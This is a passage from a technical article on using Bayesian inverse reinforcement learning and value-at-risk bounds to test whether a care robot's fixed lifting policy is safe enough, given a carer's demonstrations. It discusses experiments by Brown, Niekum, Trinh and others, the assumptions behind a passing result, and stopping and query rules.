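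The 495 samples probably aren't independent, although the calculation above assumes they are. With steps of 0.01, a weight typically changes by only 0.1 or 0.2 between kept samples, on a scale from −1 to 1. If the demonstrations leave a wide range of weights open, successive samples will be similar. If the 495 samples carry only as much information as 100 independent ones, the same formula would put the bound at the 99th loss out of 100, or about the 490th in the list. If they carry as much as fewer than 59, even the largest loss would not be a 95% confidence bound.

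Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how long PolicyWalk takes to produce the equivalent of one independent sample. It took 0.86 seconds on a grid with 9 states and 246 seconds on one with 144. They inferred a separate reward for every state, which is harder than inferring eight weights, so these times do not apply to Brown and Niekum's grids. They also used a standard diagnostic to check whether their own, faster sampler had converged, and a ward's tester should do the same.

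The tester needs such a check even though there is a theorem about convergence. Ramachandran and Amir prove that PolicyWalk converges quickly under a uniform prior if the rewards shrink as the number of states grows. They argue that this condition is harmless because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But with β fixed, smaller rewards imply a more random expert, so the proof does not cover the case where the tester wants to assume a highly reliable carer.

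### Results with clean demonstrations

Brown and Niekum tested the method on 200 random grid worlds of 9 by 9 cells. Each cell has one of eight kinds of terrain, and the reward for each kind is unknown. The agent can move up, down, left or right, but 30% of the time it slips sideways. For each grid, the researchers drew a true reward at random, computed the best policy for it, and used that policy as the expert, with demonstrations of 100 steps each. The expert made no mistakes, so they set β to 100. They then tested the policy that was best for the most probable reward given those same demonstrations.

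The researchers knew the true reward, so they could check the value-at-risk bounds against the true loss. They also compared these bounds with the worst-case bound from feature counts, which was never too low but was much too high. The value-at-risk bounds were almost never too low, were much tighter, and settled close to the true loss after a few demonstrations.

Another experiment is closer to the ward's situation because its policies did not come from the demonstrations. The researchers made the optimal policy choose a wrong action in 0 to 64 of the 81 cells, selected at random. After one demonstration, the feature-count bound overshot the true loss by about four times as much as the loosest value-at-risk bound. The bounds were too low more often when the policy had more faults, except for the very cautious bound at the 99% level. After nine demonstrations, the bounds held in more than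 95% of trials even for policies that were wrong in over three quarters of the cells.

These results show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold. The true weights came from the same uniform distribution used as the prior, and the expert was as reliable as a β of 100 implies. Under those conditions, a correctly computed 95% value at risk should cover the true loss in about 95% of trials. On these grids, 495 correlated samples were enough for this, which was not obvious beforehand. The trials did not test how the bound behaves with a carer whose priorities are unlikely under the prior, or with one who makes mistakes.

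### How many demonstrations a bound needs

Some older bounds need neither a prior nor a value for β. Syed and Schapire's bound applies to policies trained by particular methods, including one by Abbeel and Ng. Brown and Niekum used Abbeel and Ng's method to train policies on the 200 grids and compared the two kinds of bound.

| Bound on the loss, at 95% confidence | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations |
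| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% value at risk | 0.94 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 99% value at risk | 1.14 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 |

They calculate that Syed and Schapire's bound would require 23,146 demonstrations to fall to 0.94, the level the value-at-risk bound reaches with one demonstration. On average, the 95% value-at-risk bound held in 98% of trials.

The loss on these grids cannot exceed 10. The absolute weights sum to 1, so the rewards of the best and worst cells differ by at most 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, these differences add up to at most 10 over all steps. A bound of 142.59 is therefore uninformative, while a bound of 0.94 rules out more than nine tenths of the possible range.

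The published figures for the older bound do not match the experiment's settings. With eight features, a discount factor of 0.9 and 95% confidence, the formula that Brown and Niekum print gives a bound of about 102 for one demonstration and requires about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.94. It gives the published value of 142.59 only with a discount factor of 0.95 and 5% confidence. After correction, the older bound still needs thousands of demonstrations to match what the newer bound achieves with one, and it needs 104 just to fall below 10.

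Trinh and colleagues made a similar comparison on grids with four features. They calculated how many demonstrations the older bounds need for a given normalised loss. To the nearest thousand, the results are:

| Normalised loss to guarantee | Syed and Schapire's bound | Abbeel and Ng's bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 3,654,000 | 1,624,000 |
| 0.2 | 914,000 | 406,000 |
| 0.3 | 406,000 | 180,000 |
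| 0.4 | 228,000 | 102,000 |
| 0.5 | 146,000 | 65,000 |

On a 5 by 5 grid, the paper's own value-at-risk bound came close to zero within five or six demonstrations, each a single action in a single state. The contrast with Abbeel and Ng's bound is again somewhat overstated, because the numbers in the table match the formulas only if the thresholds are entered as raw losses. If the best policy beat random movement by 5 units of return, a normalised loss of 0.1 would be a raw loss of 0.5. Abbeel and Ng's bound would then need about 65,000 demonstrations instead of 1.6 million, though even 65,000 is more than any ward could collect.

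The table also shows that Abbeel and Ng's bound is tighter than Syed and Schapire's, although Brown and Niekum say the opposite. In Abbeel and Ng's formula, the number of demonstrations grows with the number of features, but in Syed and Schapire's it barely grows, so Syed and Schapire's bound is tighter only when there are more than nine features.

The older bounds require many demonstrations because they use only the total of each feature over a whole demonstration and allow those totals to vary as widely as mathematically possible. Bayesian IRL uses every action. If the carer takes a longer route to avoid a jolt, that choice is evidence about the weights, and a demonstration of 100 steps can contain many such choices. However, the resulting bound depends on the prior and the softmax model, while the older bounds hold for any weights and any way the expert chooses. Part of the reduction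 in demonstrations therefore comes from these stronger assumptions.

Assumptions explain only part of the difference. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) also uses a prior and a softmax expert. Its test is essentially the same, since a policy passes if its loss is below a chosen limit with a chosen posterior probability. The paper proves an upper bound on how many demonstrations its method needs on average before some policy passes. For a grid of 100 states with four actions, a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 4, that bound is about 1.5 trillion if the loss has to be below 0.1 with 90% probability. In the paper's experiment on 10 by 10 grids, a version of the method that chose which states to ask about met this standard after about 50 single-state demonstrations. A bound that holds for every possible case can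 be far higher than an ordinary case requires. The small numbers in Brown and Niekum's table also come from typical grids, and nobody has proved that a different task would need equally few demonstrations.

### Ranking three drivers

Brown and Niekum used the grid worlds to test whether the bound was correct. They also used the bound to choose between ready-made policies in a driving simulator. The simulated car travels faster than the traffic on a three-lane highway and can stay in its lane or move left or right, including off the road. The reward depends on the car's lane and whether it is in a collision. The expert gave one 100-step demonstration, changing lanes at random but never hitting anything or leaving the road.

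The three policies tested all avoid driving off the road. One prefers the right lane and avoids other cars, one changes lanes at random and ignores other cars, and one tries to hit them. Smaller bounds are better, and the results are averages over 20 repetitions.

| Policy | Collisions | Feature-count bound | 95% value-at-risk bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps right and avoids cars | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
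| Ignores cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Aims at cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The value-at-risk bound ranks the policies correctly, but the feature-count bound puts the safe driver last, behind the one that aims at cars. The expert used all three lanes and the safe driver mostly uses one, so their lane totals differ greatly, and the worst-case reward puts all its weight on that difference. Collisions are rarer than lane positions, so they produce smaller differences in the totals. The value-at-risk bound avoids this error because the expert's actions make such a reward unlikely. The expert changed lanes at random, which a driver who cared strongly about lanes would not do, and steered around every car, which is good evidence of wanting to avoid collisions.

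A tester needs only the order of the scores to choose the best of the three policies. But the ward has one factory policy and has to decide whether to use it, so it needs a pass mark, and the results are much less reassuring for that purpose. The safe driver scores 0.85 and the one that ignores other cars scores 1.09. A pass mark of 1 would separate them, but 1.1 would pass both and 0.8 would fail all three. The method gives no reason to choose 1. Brown and Niekum also do not report how much the bounds varied between repetitions, so it is unclear how often a single demonstration would have put the two in the wrong order. This matters because a ward has only its own set of demonstrations and cannot average over 20 sets.

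The gap is small for two reasons. First, the safe driver's bound is probably well above its true loss, because one demonstration does not rule out that the expert dislikes the right lane. More demonstrations should lower that part of the bound, as they did on the grids. Second, the scale of the reward keeps the gap small, and more demonstrations do not change that scale. If the collision figures are for runs of 100 steps, like the demonstration, the driver that ignores cars is in a collision about 14% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, collisions could then add at most about 1.4 to this driver's loss, even if the expert cared about nothing else. A pass mark of 1.5 would approve a car that has a collision about every seven steps, even though it looks strict next to the largest possible loss in this task, which is again 10.

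## The assumptions behind a passing result

Suppose the ward will accept a policy loss of up to 0.5, tests the factory lift and gets a bound of 0.3. The lift passes. Before staff can conclude that the robot is safe enough for this patient, they have to accept six premises:

1. The carer pursues one fixed reward throughout the demonstrations.
2. The carer's mistakes follow the softmax model, and the tester has chosen the right β.
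3. The carer's reward is a weighted sum of features that the robot also measures.
4. The model of the task is right, including its transition probabilities and discount factor.
5. The robot can do what the carer can do, and the same state means the same thing for both.
6. The prior includes the carer's true reward, and the sampler has explored the posterior properly.

If all six assumptions hold, the robot's loss is probably below the limit. Staff must still judge whether the limit is strict enough and whether the robot could cause a rare disaster even with a low average loss.

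The result's two percentages account for uncertainty about the carer's reward and for chance in the sampling, but not for the possibility that a premise is false. If staff are 95% sure of each of the six premises and their doubts are independent, the probability that all six hold is about 74%. Multiplying this by the 95% level of the value at risk gives about 70%, which is the most the staff can count on.

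### When ambiguity does no harm

Many reward functions can fit the carer's behaviour even if every premise holds. Suppose the tester has watched long enough to know the exact probability of every action in every state. Cao and colleagues studied this case for an expert who gets a small bonus for varying the actions, a close relative of the softmax expert. They prove that one can pick any number v(s) for each state and construct a reward that explains the behaviour perfectly, so with 100 states, 100 numbers remain undetermined.

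This sounds fatal for the test, but it is harmless. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that two rewards produce the same softmax behaviour only if they differ in two ways. They can split an action's reward differently among its possible outcomes, as long as the average stays the same. They can also differ by a term v(s) − γv(s′), where s′ is the next state. Over a whole run, these terms cancel:

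v(s₀) − γv(s₁) + γv(s₁) − γ²v(s₂) + … = v(s₀).

The value of every policy therefore shifts by the same amount, the average of v over the starting positions. The policy loss is a difference between two values, so it stays the same. This is why it does not matter that the tester cannot find out which of these rewards the carer has.

This relies on the carer's mistakes. The tester can learn something about how much worse a rough lift is from whether the carer chooses it 1% or 10% of the time. An expert who never errs reveals only which actions are best. Skalse and Abate show that, outside trivial environments, such an expert's behaviour does not determine how the other policies rank. A robot that takes only the actions a perfect expert would take still has zero loss under every candidate reward, but the loss of a robot that falls short depends on the candidate.

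A few recorded lifts leave much more uncertain than unlimited observation would. In the first example with the factory lift, the shortfall could be anything from just above 0 to 0.61. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose measuring ambiguity by the largest error it can cause in the task at hand. If the task is to estimate the shortfall, the safest guess is the midpoint, about 0.305, which can be off by up to that much. A ward that only has to pass or fail the robot may not need an estimate that precise. The ambiguity doesn't matter if the limit is 0.7, because the lift passes under every candidate, but it matters if the limit is 0.3, because the lift passes under some candidates and fails under others.

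Where ambiguity about the reward matters, varied demonstrations can reduce it. Cao and colleagues show that behaviour in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determines the reward up to a constant, which cancels in the policy loss. They also generalise a 2021 result by Kim and colleagues on rewards that depend only on the state, like those Brown and Niekum use. On the ward, the carer could demonstrate with the bed at several heights or with mannequins of different weights.

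### One carer, one set of priorities

A carer may be gentle in the morning and hurried at the end of a shift, or the recordings may come from two carers who disagree. In the earlier example, the fast lift jolts the patient. Suppose one carer puts 0.9 of the weight on avoiding jolts and always lifts slowly, while another puts 0.9 on saving time and always lifts fast. The ward records 50 lifts from each and gives all 100 to the software, with β = 1.

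The software looks for a single carer who would lift slowly half the time, and finds one who puts 0.4 of the weight on jolting and is indifferent between slow and fast lifts. By this hypothetical carer's standard, any robot's loss is small. The 95% value at risk for a robot that lifts fast is about 0.33, although its loss by the gentle carer's standard is 2.5.

If carers have different standards, the tester can compare the robot with each carer separately, but the ward's staff must then decide whose standard counts, which no calculation can settle. If one carer's priorities change for a known reason, such as the patient's pain, the tester can include that reason in the state and keep a single reward.

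The carer's priorities can also change during a lift, for instance once the patient is safely above the wheelchair. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a changing reward adds ambiguity at every time step, so they look for the explanation with the fewest changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the end of the task, finds the longest stretch that a single reward can explain, and then starts a new stretch. It is fast and provably finds the minimum number of changes. But the carer's priorities may change more often than the minimum, so the method still relies on an assumption, though a milder one than a single fixed reward.

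### How the carer makes mistakes

Brown and Niekum tested different values of β on their grid worlds with an expert who, at each step, took the best action with a probability of 80% and a random one otherwise. With β between 1 and 10, the bounds were still highly accurate and tighter than the feature-count bound. With β = 50, they were often too low. That value is within the range of 25 to 500 that earlier researchers had used for expert demonstrations.

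It is encouraging that the lower values worked, because this expert did not follow the softmax model either. Softmax experts seldom make serious mistakes, while this one was as likely to choose a disastrous action as a slightly inferior one.

The two lifts show why a high β makes the bound too low. The carer puts 0.9 of the weight on jolting, so a robot that lifts fast has a true loss of 2.5. The ward has two recordings, one of a slow lift and one of a fast lift that the carer chose by mistake. Before seeing them, the tester considers every split of the weight between jolting and time equally likely. The fast robot's 95% value at risk is 2.65 with β = 0.5, just above the true loss, but 0.59 with β = 5. Setting β = 5 assumes that the carer would almost never choose a lift that is worse by 2.5, so after seeing both lifts in the recordings, the software infers that they are about equally good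 and that the robot's choice between them hardly matters.

More recordings do not correct this. A carer with a true β of 0.5 lifts slowly about 78% of the time. If the tester assumes a β of 5 and counts every lift, the software's estimates eventually converge to a weight of 0.45 for jolting and a loss of 0.25, a tenth of the true loss.

Skalse and Abate also prove that, given unlimited data, a softmax model with the wrong β still ranks all policies correctly, and that no other error in the model is harmless in this sense. In their setting the reward can be of any size, so a wrong β only makes it too large or too small. Brown and Niekum fix the size, so the error changes the balance between the weights instead. A tester could let the size vary, which amounts to estimating β along with the weights, and report the normalised loss, which doesn't depend on the size. With only a few demonstrations,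 a low β is the more cautious choice. It made the bounds looser in the grid experiment, so a good robot may fail unless the tester collects more demonstrations.

No value of β describes a carer whose mistakes all go in one direction. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases and inferred their rewards, once with the correct model of the bias and once with a softmax model with β = 10. Using the wrong model harmed the inference far more than the biases themselves did. In one example, a short-sighted person looks at most four steps ahead and heads for the only reward in view, missing a better one further away. The softmax model can explain this only if the reward in view is not much worse than the distant one. Similarly, under the softmax model, a carer who doesn't foresee that a quick start will twist the patient's back ten seconds later looks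 like a carer who doesn't mind the twist.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the carer's biases and reward cannot be inferred together from the recordings without further assumptions. They split behaviour into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into actions, well or badly. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. A carer who wants to be gentle and chooses well therefore produces the same recordings as one who wants to be cruel and always picks the action that least serves that aim.

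Preferring simple explanations does not help identify what the carer wants. The cruel carer is about as simple to describe as the gentle one, since the description only reverses the reward and the planner. A carer that wants nothing and just happens to move this way is even simpler to describe. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account of human biases is more complicated than these absurd ones, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

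If the tester cannot rule out either a reward R or its opposite, −R, no policy can have a worst-case bound on its loss below half the gap between the best and worst policies under R. For any policy, the losses under R and −R add up to that gap, so at least one of them is half the gap or more.

Solving this problem requires assuming something about people that the recordings cannot show, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. A softmax model with a positive β is one such assumption, because it implies that carers tend to choose what is better by their own standard. That seems safe to believe about an experienced carer, but staff believe it because they know carers, and the test provides no evidence for it.

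### If the model of the carer is nearly right

Every model of a carer is somewhat wrong, and even a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. For any set of recordings in a task with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. This person has an exaggerated tendency to make precisely the recorded movements. Those movements are such a tiny part of all possible ones that the tendency barely changes the person's overall behaviour, but it changes what the recordings imply about the person's reward.

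No real carer has a quirk tailored to the recordings, so Hong and colleagues also prove a more hopeful result. If the model and the person both satisfy a condition called log-concavity, the average squared error in the reward is at most proportional to the gap between them. Roughly, the condition requires that raising the reward for an option never makes a person less likely to choose it. Even a simple navigation task in the paper violates this condition.

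In the experiments, the error in the reward shrank steadily as the model improved. One experiment used recordings of ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The closer the assumed model was to the players' actual behaviour, the better it recovered the position of the landing pad. This is good evidence that real human errors need not ruin the inference. However, each experiment had only one unknown number, such as the pad's position, and the proofs assume that the recordings determine the reward uniquely. With eight unknown weights, a mistake can distort the result in many more ways.

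Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic and conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. One of their proofs relies on rewards close to zero, where a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred preferences. Brown and Niekum's rule that the weights' absolute values add up to 1 does not entirely prevent this problem. Every cell of their grids has exactly one of eight terrains, so a weight of ⅛ on each terrain gives every cell the same reward. All policies then tie, as they would if every weight were zero.

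### A harm that nobody measures

Suppose that pain matters most to a patient with a sore shoulder, but the robot measures only time and jolting. The carer can lift the patient under the arms or under the hips:

| Lift | Time | Jolt | Pain (not measured) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under the arms | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Under the hips | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The carer's true weights are −0.1 on time, −0.1 on jolting and −0.8 on pain. Lifting under the arms then has a return of −2.6, and lifting under the hips has a return of −0.3, so the carer always lifts under the hips. The factory robot lifts under the arms, so its true loss is 2.3.

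The tester knows that delay and jolting are both bad, so they rule out positive weights on either. On the measured features, lifting under the arms is faster and no rougher, so it is at least as good under every remaining reward, and the robot's loss is zero under all of them. The robot therefore passes with a bound of zero for any β, and a thousand more demonstrations would not change this.

Ruling out positive weights is sensible, but here it hides the problem. With a uniform prior over positive and negative weights, the software could explain the slow lifts as something the carer enjoys. The 95% value at risk would then be 0.93 after one demonstration with β = 1. That explanation is wrong and 0.93 is still too low, but the result might have made somebody ask why the carer takes so long.

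A tester can look for this kind of failure by checking how well the best candidate reward explains the recordings. A reward with no positive weights gives the carer's choice a probability of at most one half. Ten lifts under the hips in a row would therefore have a probability of at most 1 in 1,024, which is a strong sign that something is missing. But the check can fail if the lift under the hips also jolts the patient less. A penalty for jolting would then explain the carer's choices well, and the check would not reveal that the software had left out the pain.

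The reward in Brown and Niekum's driving task leaves out tailgating, although the simulator records it. A driver who always followed the next car too closely but never hit it would therefore receive no penalty for tailgating in the test.

### The model of the lift

The tester uses the transition probabilities both to interpret the carer's choices, which requires the probabilities the carer has in mind, and to calculate the robot's loss, which requires the real ones. If carers overestimate their control over a patient who may slump, as people often do with chance events, no single set of probabilities is right for both purposes.

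Skalse and Abate prove that even the slightest error in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can, in the worst case, make the inferred reward badly wrong. On their scale, where 1 is the greatest possible distance between two rewards, no guarantee better than 0.5 is possible. This is partly because the terms v(s) − γv(s′) cancel only if the discount factor is right. If the tester uses 0.90 and the carer uses 0.91, every step leaves a remainder of 0.01 × v(s′). Since v can be arbitrarily large, the remainder can be larger than the reward itself.

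A handful of features whose weights add up to 1 leaves much less room for such extremes, so the worst case probably overstates the danger to Brown and Niekum's test. For people who misjudge the transition probabilities, Hong and colleagues prove that the gap between the model and the person is at most proportional to the misjudgement. But the constant of proportionality is large: 800 with four actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9. The result shows that better models help in the long run, but not that a particular model is good enough.

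A good fit to the recordings also doesn't show that the discount factor is right. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) includes a toy problem in which two experts share a reward but discount it differently. For every pair of discount factors the researchers tried, some reward reproduced both experts' policies exactly. About 40% of these rewards did badly on new tasks.

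A ward can estimate the real transition probabilities by running the robot on a mannequin, although a mannequin doesn't tense up as a patient might. For the discount factor and the carer's beliefs, the ward can repeat the test with several plausible values and use the highest bound. If a small change in these values turns a pass into a fail, the pass is weak evidence that the robot is safe.

### Two different bodies

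If the tester is wrong about which actions the carer could have taken, they may misjudge the carer's priorities from the same recording. Suppose the carer cares mostly about jolting but lifts fast because they cannot hold the patient's weight long enough for a slow lift. The robot can do both lifts, and the tester assumes that the carer could too.

With the two candidate rewards from the earlier example and β = 1, two fast lifts raise the probability that the carer cares mostly about time from 50% to 99%. A robot that lifts fast then has a 95% value at risk of zero. By the carer's real standard, its loss is 2.5, because it could have lifted slowly. Skalse and Abate note that Freedman, Shah and Dragan studied errors of this kind in 2020 and found that they can be catastrophic.

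The same action may have different results when the robot performs it with grippers than when the carer performs it by hand. Suppose a certain grip slips one time in ten when the carer uses it. One candidate reward gives zero whether or not the grip slips. Another gives −9 for a slip and +1 for a secure hold, which also averages zero for the carer. Both predict the same behaviour from the carer. If the robot slips one time in five, the average under the second reward falls to −1, while the first still gives zero. The ambiguity between the rewards is harmless when the robot's actions have the same effects as the carer's, but here it changes the robot's loss. Skalse and Abate prove that any difference in transition probabilities, however small, removes the guarantee. The two rewards could be told apart only by observing the carer in a situation with a different risk of slipping.

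The most direct remedy is for the carer to demonstrate by guiding the robot's arms, so that the carer and the robot have the same actions with the same effects. But people unfamiliar with a robot's controls make mistakes unrelated to their aims, so the tester would need a lower β, at least until the carer has practised.

### The prior and the sampler

A prior can fail by excluding the true reward. Suppose staff rule out positive weights on pressure, but the carer presses firmly to steady the patient. The right reward will then have zero probability, however many demonstrations are added. Brown and Niekum's uniform prior avoids this because it includes every set of weights on the chosen features.

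Even when the prior includes the truth, the value at risk is less reliable for some carers than for others. If the prior matches the population of carers, a 95% value at risk is at least as high as the true loss for 95% of them on average, but for a particular carer it can always be too low. Suppose the prior allows any split of the weight between time and jolting, and this carer cares only about jolting. The true loss of a robot that lifts fast is then 3, the highest loss that any split allows. The value at risk is 2.85 after one slow lift with β = 1, and it stays below 3 however many lifts follow. The gap is small here, but the value at risk is most likely to be too low for the carers whose standards are hardest to meet.

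The sampler can also make the bound too low if it explores only some of the plausible rewards and misses those under which the robot does badly. The confidence level does not account for this risk, because it is calculated as if the samples represented the whole posterior. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier fast method by Chan and van der Schaar for covering too few of the plausible rewards. The method ties the reward to a single estimate of how good each action is, which makes the posterior much too narrow.

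Their method replaces sampling with a formula that approximates the posterior. They recommend fitting it to extra states as well as the expert's, because otherwise it gets no training in states the expert never visited. Those states matter a great deal when testing a ready-made robot, because its own mistakes can lead it there. On small problems, a tester can compare the approximation with a long run of an exact sampler. It also helps to start the sampler from several very different sets of weights. If the runs give different bounds, at least one of them has not explored the whole posterior, and the ward should not rely on the lowest bound.

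## Deciding when demonstrations suffice and what to do after a failed test

A robot can fail the test because its policy is bad for the patient, or because the carer's recordings fit so many rewards that the policy does badly under some of them. A bad policy needs repair, but if the recordings fit too many rewards, the policy may be good and the carer should record more demonstrations.

The value-at-risk bound doesn't separate these cases, because it comes from the high end of the list of losses. But the tester has the whole list and can count how many sampled rewards put the robot over the limit. The earlier choice between a fast lift and a slow one can serve as an example, with every split of the weight between time and jolting equally likely beforehand, β = 1, and a loss limit of 0.5. The carer lifts slowly every time.

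| Slow lifts demonstrated | Chance that a slow robot is over the limit | Chance that a fast robot is over the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30% | 50% |
| 1 | 12% | 71% |
| 2 | 4% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 97% |

A robot passes if this chance is at most 5%. Both robots fail after one demonstration, but the slow one passes after two. The fast one keeps failing, and after five demonstrations staff can be more than 95% sure that its policy is the problem. Before that, they should treat the cause of its failure as undecided.

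If a robot's true loss is almost exactly 0.5, the chance may remain neither high nor low even after many demonstrations. By then the sampled losses should be close together, so staff will at least know roughly how large the loss is.

### A rule for stopping

Trinh and colleagues call a set of demonstrations *sufficient* when

P(loss(π, R) ≤ ε | demonstrations) ≥ α,

where R is the expert's unknown reward, ε is the tolerable loss and α is the required probability, for example 95%. They use the normalised loss, so ε is a percentage. The software recalculates the value-at-risk bound after each demonstration, and the carer can stop once it is no higher than ε.

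In their experiments, the robot also adopts a new policy after each demonstration, the one best for the most probable reward. The bound can therefore fall because either the evidence or the policy has improved. A factory policy stays the same, so further demonstrations can show that it is good but cannot improve it. The rule therefore needs a maximum number of demonstrations, and staff should look at the whole list of losses when the carer reaches it.

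The carer need not demonstrate from every starting position. Brown and Niekum illustrate this with a small grid world and three demonstrations from different starting cells. The third demonstration added no information about the reward, so every value-at-risk bound was already below 0.0074 after two. The worst-case bound from feature counts needed all three.

### Simulations and a study with 11 people

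Trinh and colleagues tested their rule in four simulated environments: a grid world, a driving task, a lunar lander, and a task of moving a robot smoothly to a goal while avoiding a pit of lava. They compared it with two simpler rules. The convergence rule stops when the learned policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. The validation rule sets aside some demonstrations at regular intervals and stops when the policy chooses the expert's action in all of them.

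To score the rules, they counted correct stops (TP), stops while the loss was still too high (FP), and failures to stop although the loss was low enough (FN). The F1 score combines the three:

F1 = TP / (TP + ½(FP + FN)).

A perfect rule scores 1. The value-at-risk rule scored close to 1 in the grid and driving tasks at every limit from 0.1 to 0.5. Across the experiments, it scored significantly higher than the convergence rule, but its scores did not differ significantly from the validation rule's.

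The value-at-risk rule improved on the validation rule by needing fewer demonstrations, at least 25% fewer in the grid and driving tasks. The validation rule uses up demonstrations for checking and, like any test of action agreement, rejects policies that differ harmlessly from the expert's. The convergence rule needed slightly fewer demonstrations than the value-at-risk rule in those two tasks, but it often stopped too early, because a few similar demonstrations in a row can leave even a bad policy unchanged.

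F1 treats both kinds of error as equally bad. A rule with 90 correct stops and 10 errors scores 0.95 whether the errors are premature stops or missed ones. On a ward, a missed stop means the carer has to do another lift, while a premature stop may injure a patient. The rate of premature stops is therefore more informative than F1. In a small experiment, that rate stayed below 5% until about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

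The number of demonstrations the rule required showed no clear trend as the share of bad demonstrations grew. Staff therefore can't rely on the rule to require more demonstrations when a carer makes more mistakes.

The researchers also recruited 11 people on a university campus to teach a simulated robot in the grid and driving tasks. Each person used all three rules without knowing which was which, then rated the learned policy from 1 to 5. The limit on the normalised loss was 0.3.

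| Rule | Share of grid states needed | Rating, grid | Share of driving states needed | Rating, driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Value at risk | 0.22 | 4.31 | 0.25 | 4.15 |
| Convergence | 0.45 | 3.47 | 0.69 | 3.00 |
| Validation | 0.64 | 4.00 | 0.60 | 4.00 |

The reduction in the number of demonstrations was statistically significant in both tasks, but the differences in ratings were not. With only 11 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in how much people liked the policies.

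People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated experts did at the same limit. The simulated experts demonstrated in random states, and Trinh and colleagues suggest that people chose more informative ones. People needed fewer even though 14% of their grid demonstrations and 8% of their driving demonstrations were suboptimal. However, they had been given the reward they were teaching as a list of numbers, or had written that list themselves. A carer has no such list, so may find it harder to choose informative lifts.

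### Improvement over the factory policy

A ward that already has a factory policy may want to know whether a new policy would be better. For this, Trinh and colleagues define the percentage improvement over a baseline:

improvement = (V(new policy, R) − V(baseline, R)) / V(baseline, R).

The software calculates the improvement under each sampled reward and reports a value near the low end of the results as a lower bound, which the true improvement probably exceeds. Staff might require an improvement of at least 20%. In the grid and driving tasks, the F1 score was 1.00 for a required improvement of 20% and 0.95 for 60%. The score fell because the lower bound can underestimate the improvement, so some policies that meet the 60% requirement fail the test.

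The formula assumes that the baseline has a positive value. In the earlier example where the factory lift returned −1.045, the carer's lift was better by 0.392, but dividing by −1.045 gives an improvement of −38%. Dividing by the absolute value corrects the sign. Adding a constant to every reward still changes the percentage, though it doesn't change the normalised loss. A policy can be much better than the factory's and still hurt the patient, so staff also need a limit on the loss itself.

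### Choosing what the carer demonstrates

Software can reduce the number of lifts by suggesting where the next demonstration should start. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) calculate a separate value at risk for each possible starting state and ask for a demonstration from the state where it is highest. They stop when the value at risk is below the limit for every starting state. This is stricter than limiting the average loss, which can hide a bad result for a patient lying in an unusual position.

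When Trinh and colleagues added such requests to their rule, it needed about 13% fewer states in the grid and driving tasks, with no loss of accuracy. A carer who would otherwise give 15 demonstrations would give about two fewer. The reduction can be much larger when few states are informative. In a grid world with barriers and sparse rewards, Brown and colleagues found that random requests needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations to bring the worst loss below 0.01.

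These experiments update the robot's policy after each answer. With a fixed factory policy, the same rule can keep requesting the same demonstration. If the robot mishandles patients who lie on their side, the value at risk for that position will stay high however often the carer demonstrates it. For a fixed policy, it makes more sense to request demonstrations where the sampled losses are most evenly split between over and under the limit.

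Bajgar and colleagues describe another weakness in their 2025 paper. In a version of their example, a robot makes two choices in a row and picks at random each time. At the first choice, the right action earns 2 and the wrong one −2. At the second, the right action earns 10 and the wrong one −10. With γ = 0.9, the robot's expected loss is 2 + 0.9 × 10 = 11 from the first choice and 10 from the second. The software therefore asks for a demonstration at the first choice, where the expected loss is higher, although the second matters far more. If the robot is equally likely to start at either choice, its average loss is 10.5. Learning the right action at the first choice reduces this to 9.5, while learning it at the second reduces it to 1. The problem arises when the expert demonstrates only a single action, since a carer who demonstrates the whole lift from the first choice would also show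 what to do at the second.

Their own method looks for the demonstration expected to reveal the most about whether the robot's action in each state is right, nearly right or wrong. Their upper bound on the number of demonstrations follows from how much each one reveals. As long as no policy passes, there is a state where the robot has a real chance of making a serious mistake, and asking the expert about that state yields at least a minimum amount of information on average. Because the initial uncertainty is finite, the process has to end.

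In experiments on 10 by 10 grids with only two starting states, a version of this method that gave more weight to frequently visited states did better than querying the expert where the value at risk was highest. On 8 by 8 grids where the robot could start anywhere, the two approaches performed about equally well. A third approach, which queries the expert where the expert's next action is hardest to predict, failed completely in a grid with a "jail" cell with no exit. All actions in that cell are equally useless, so the expert acts at random there, and repeated queries about the cell provided no useful information.

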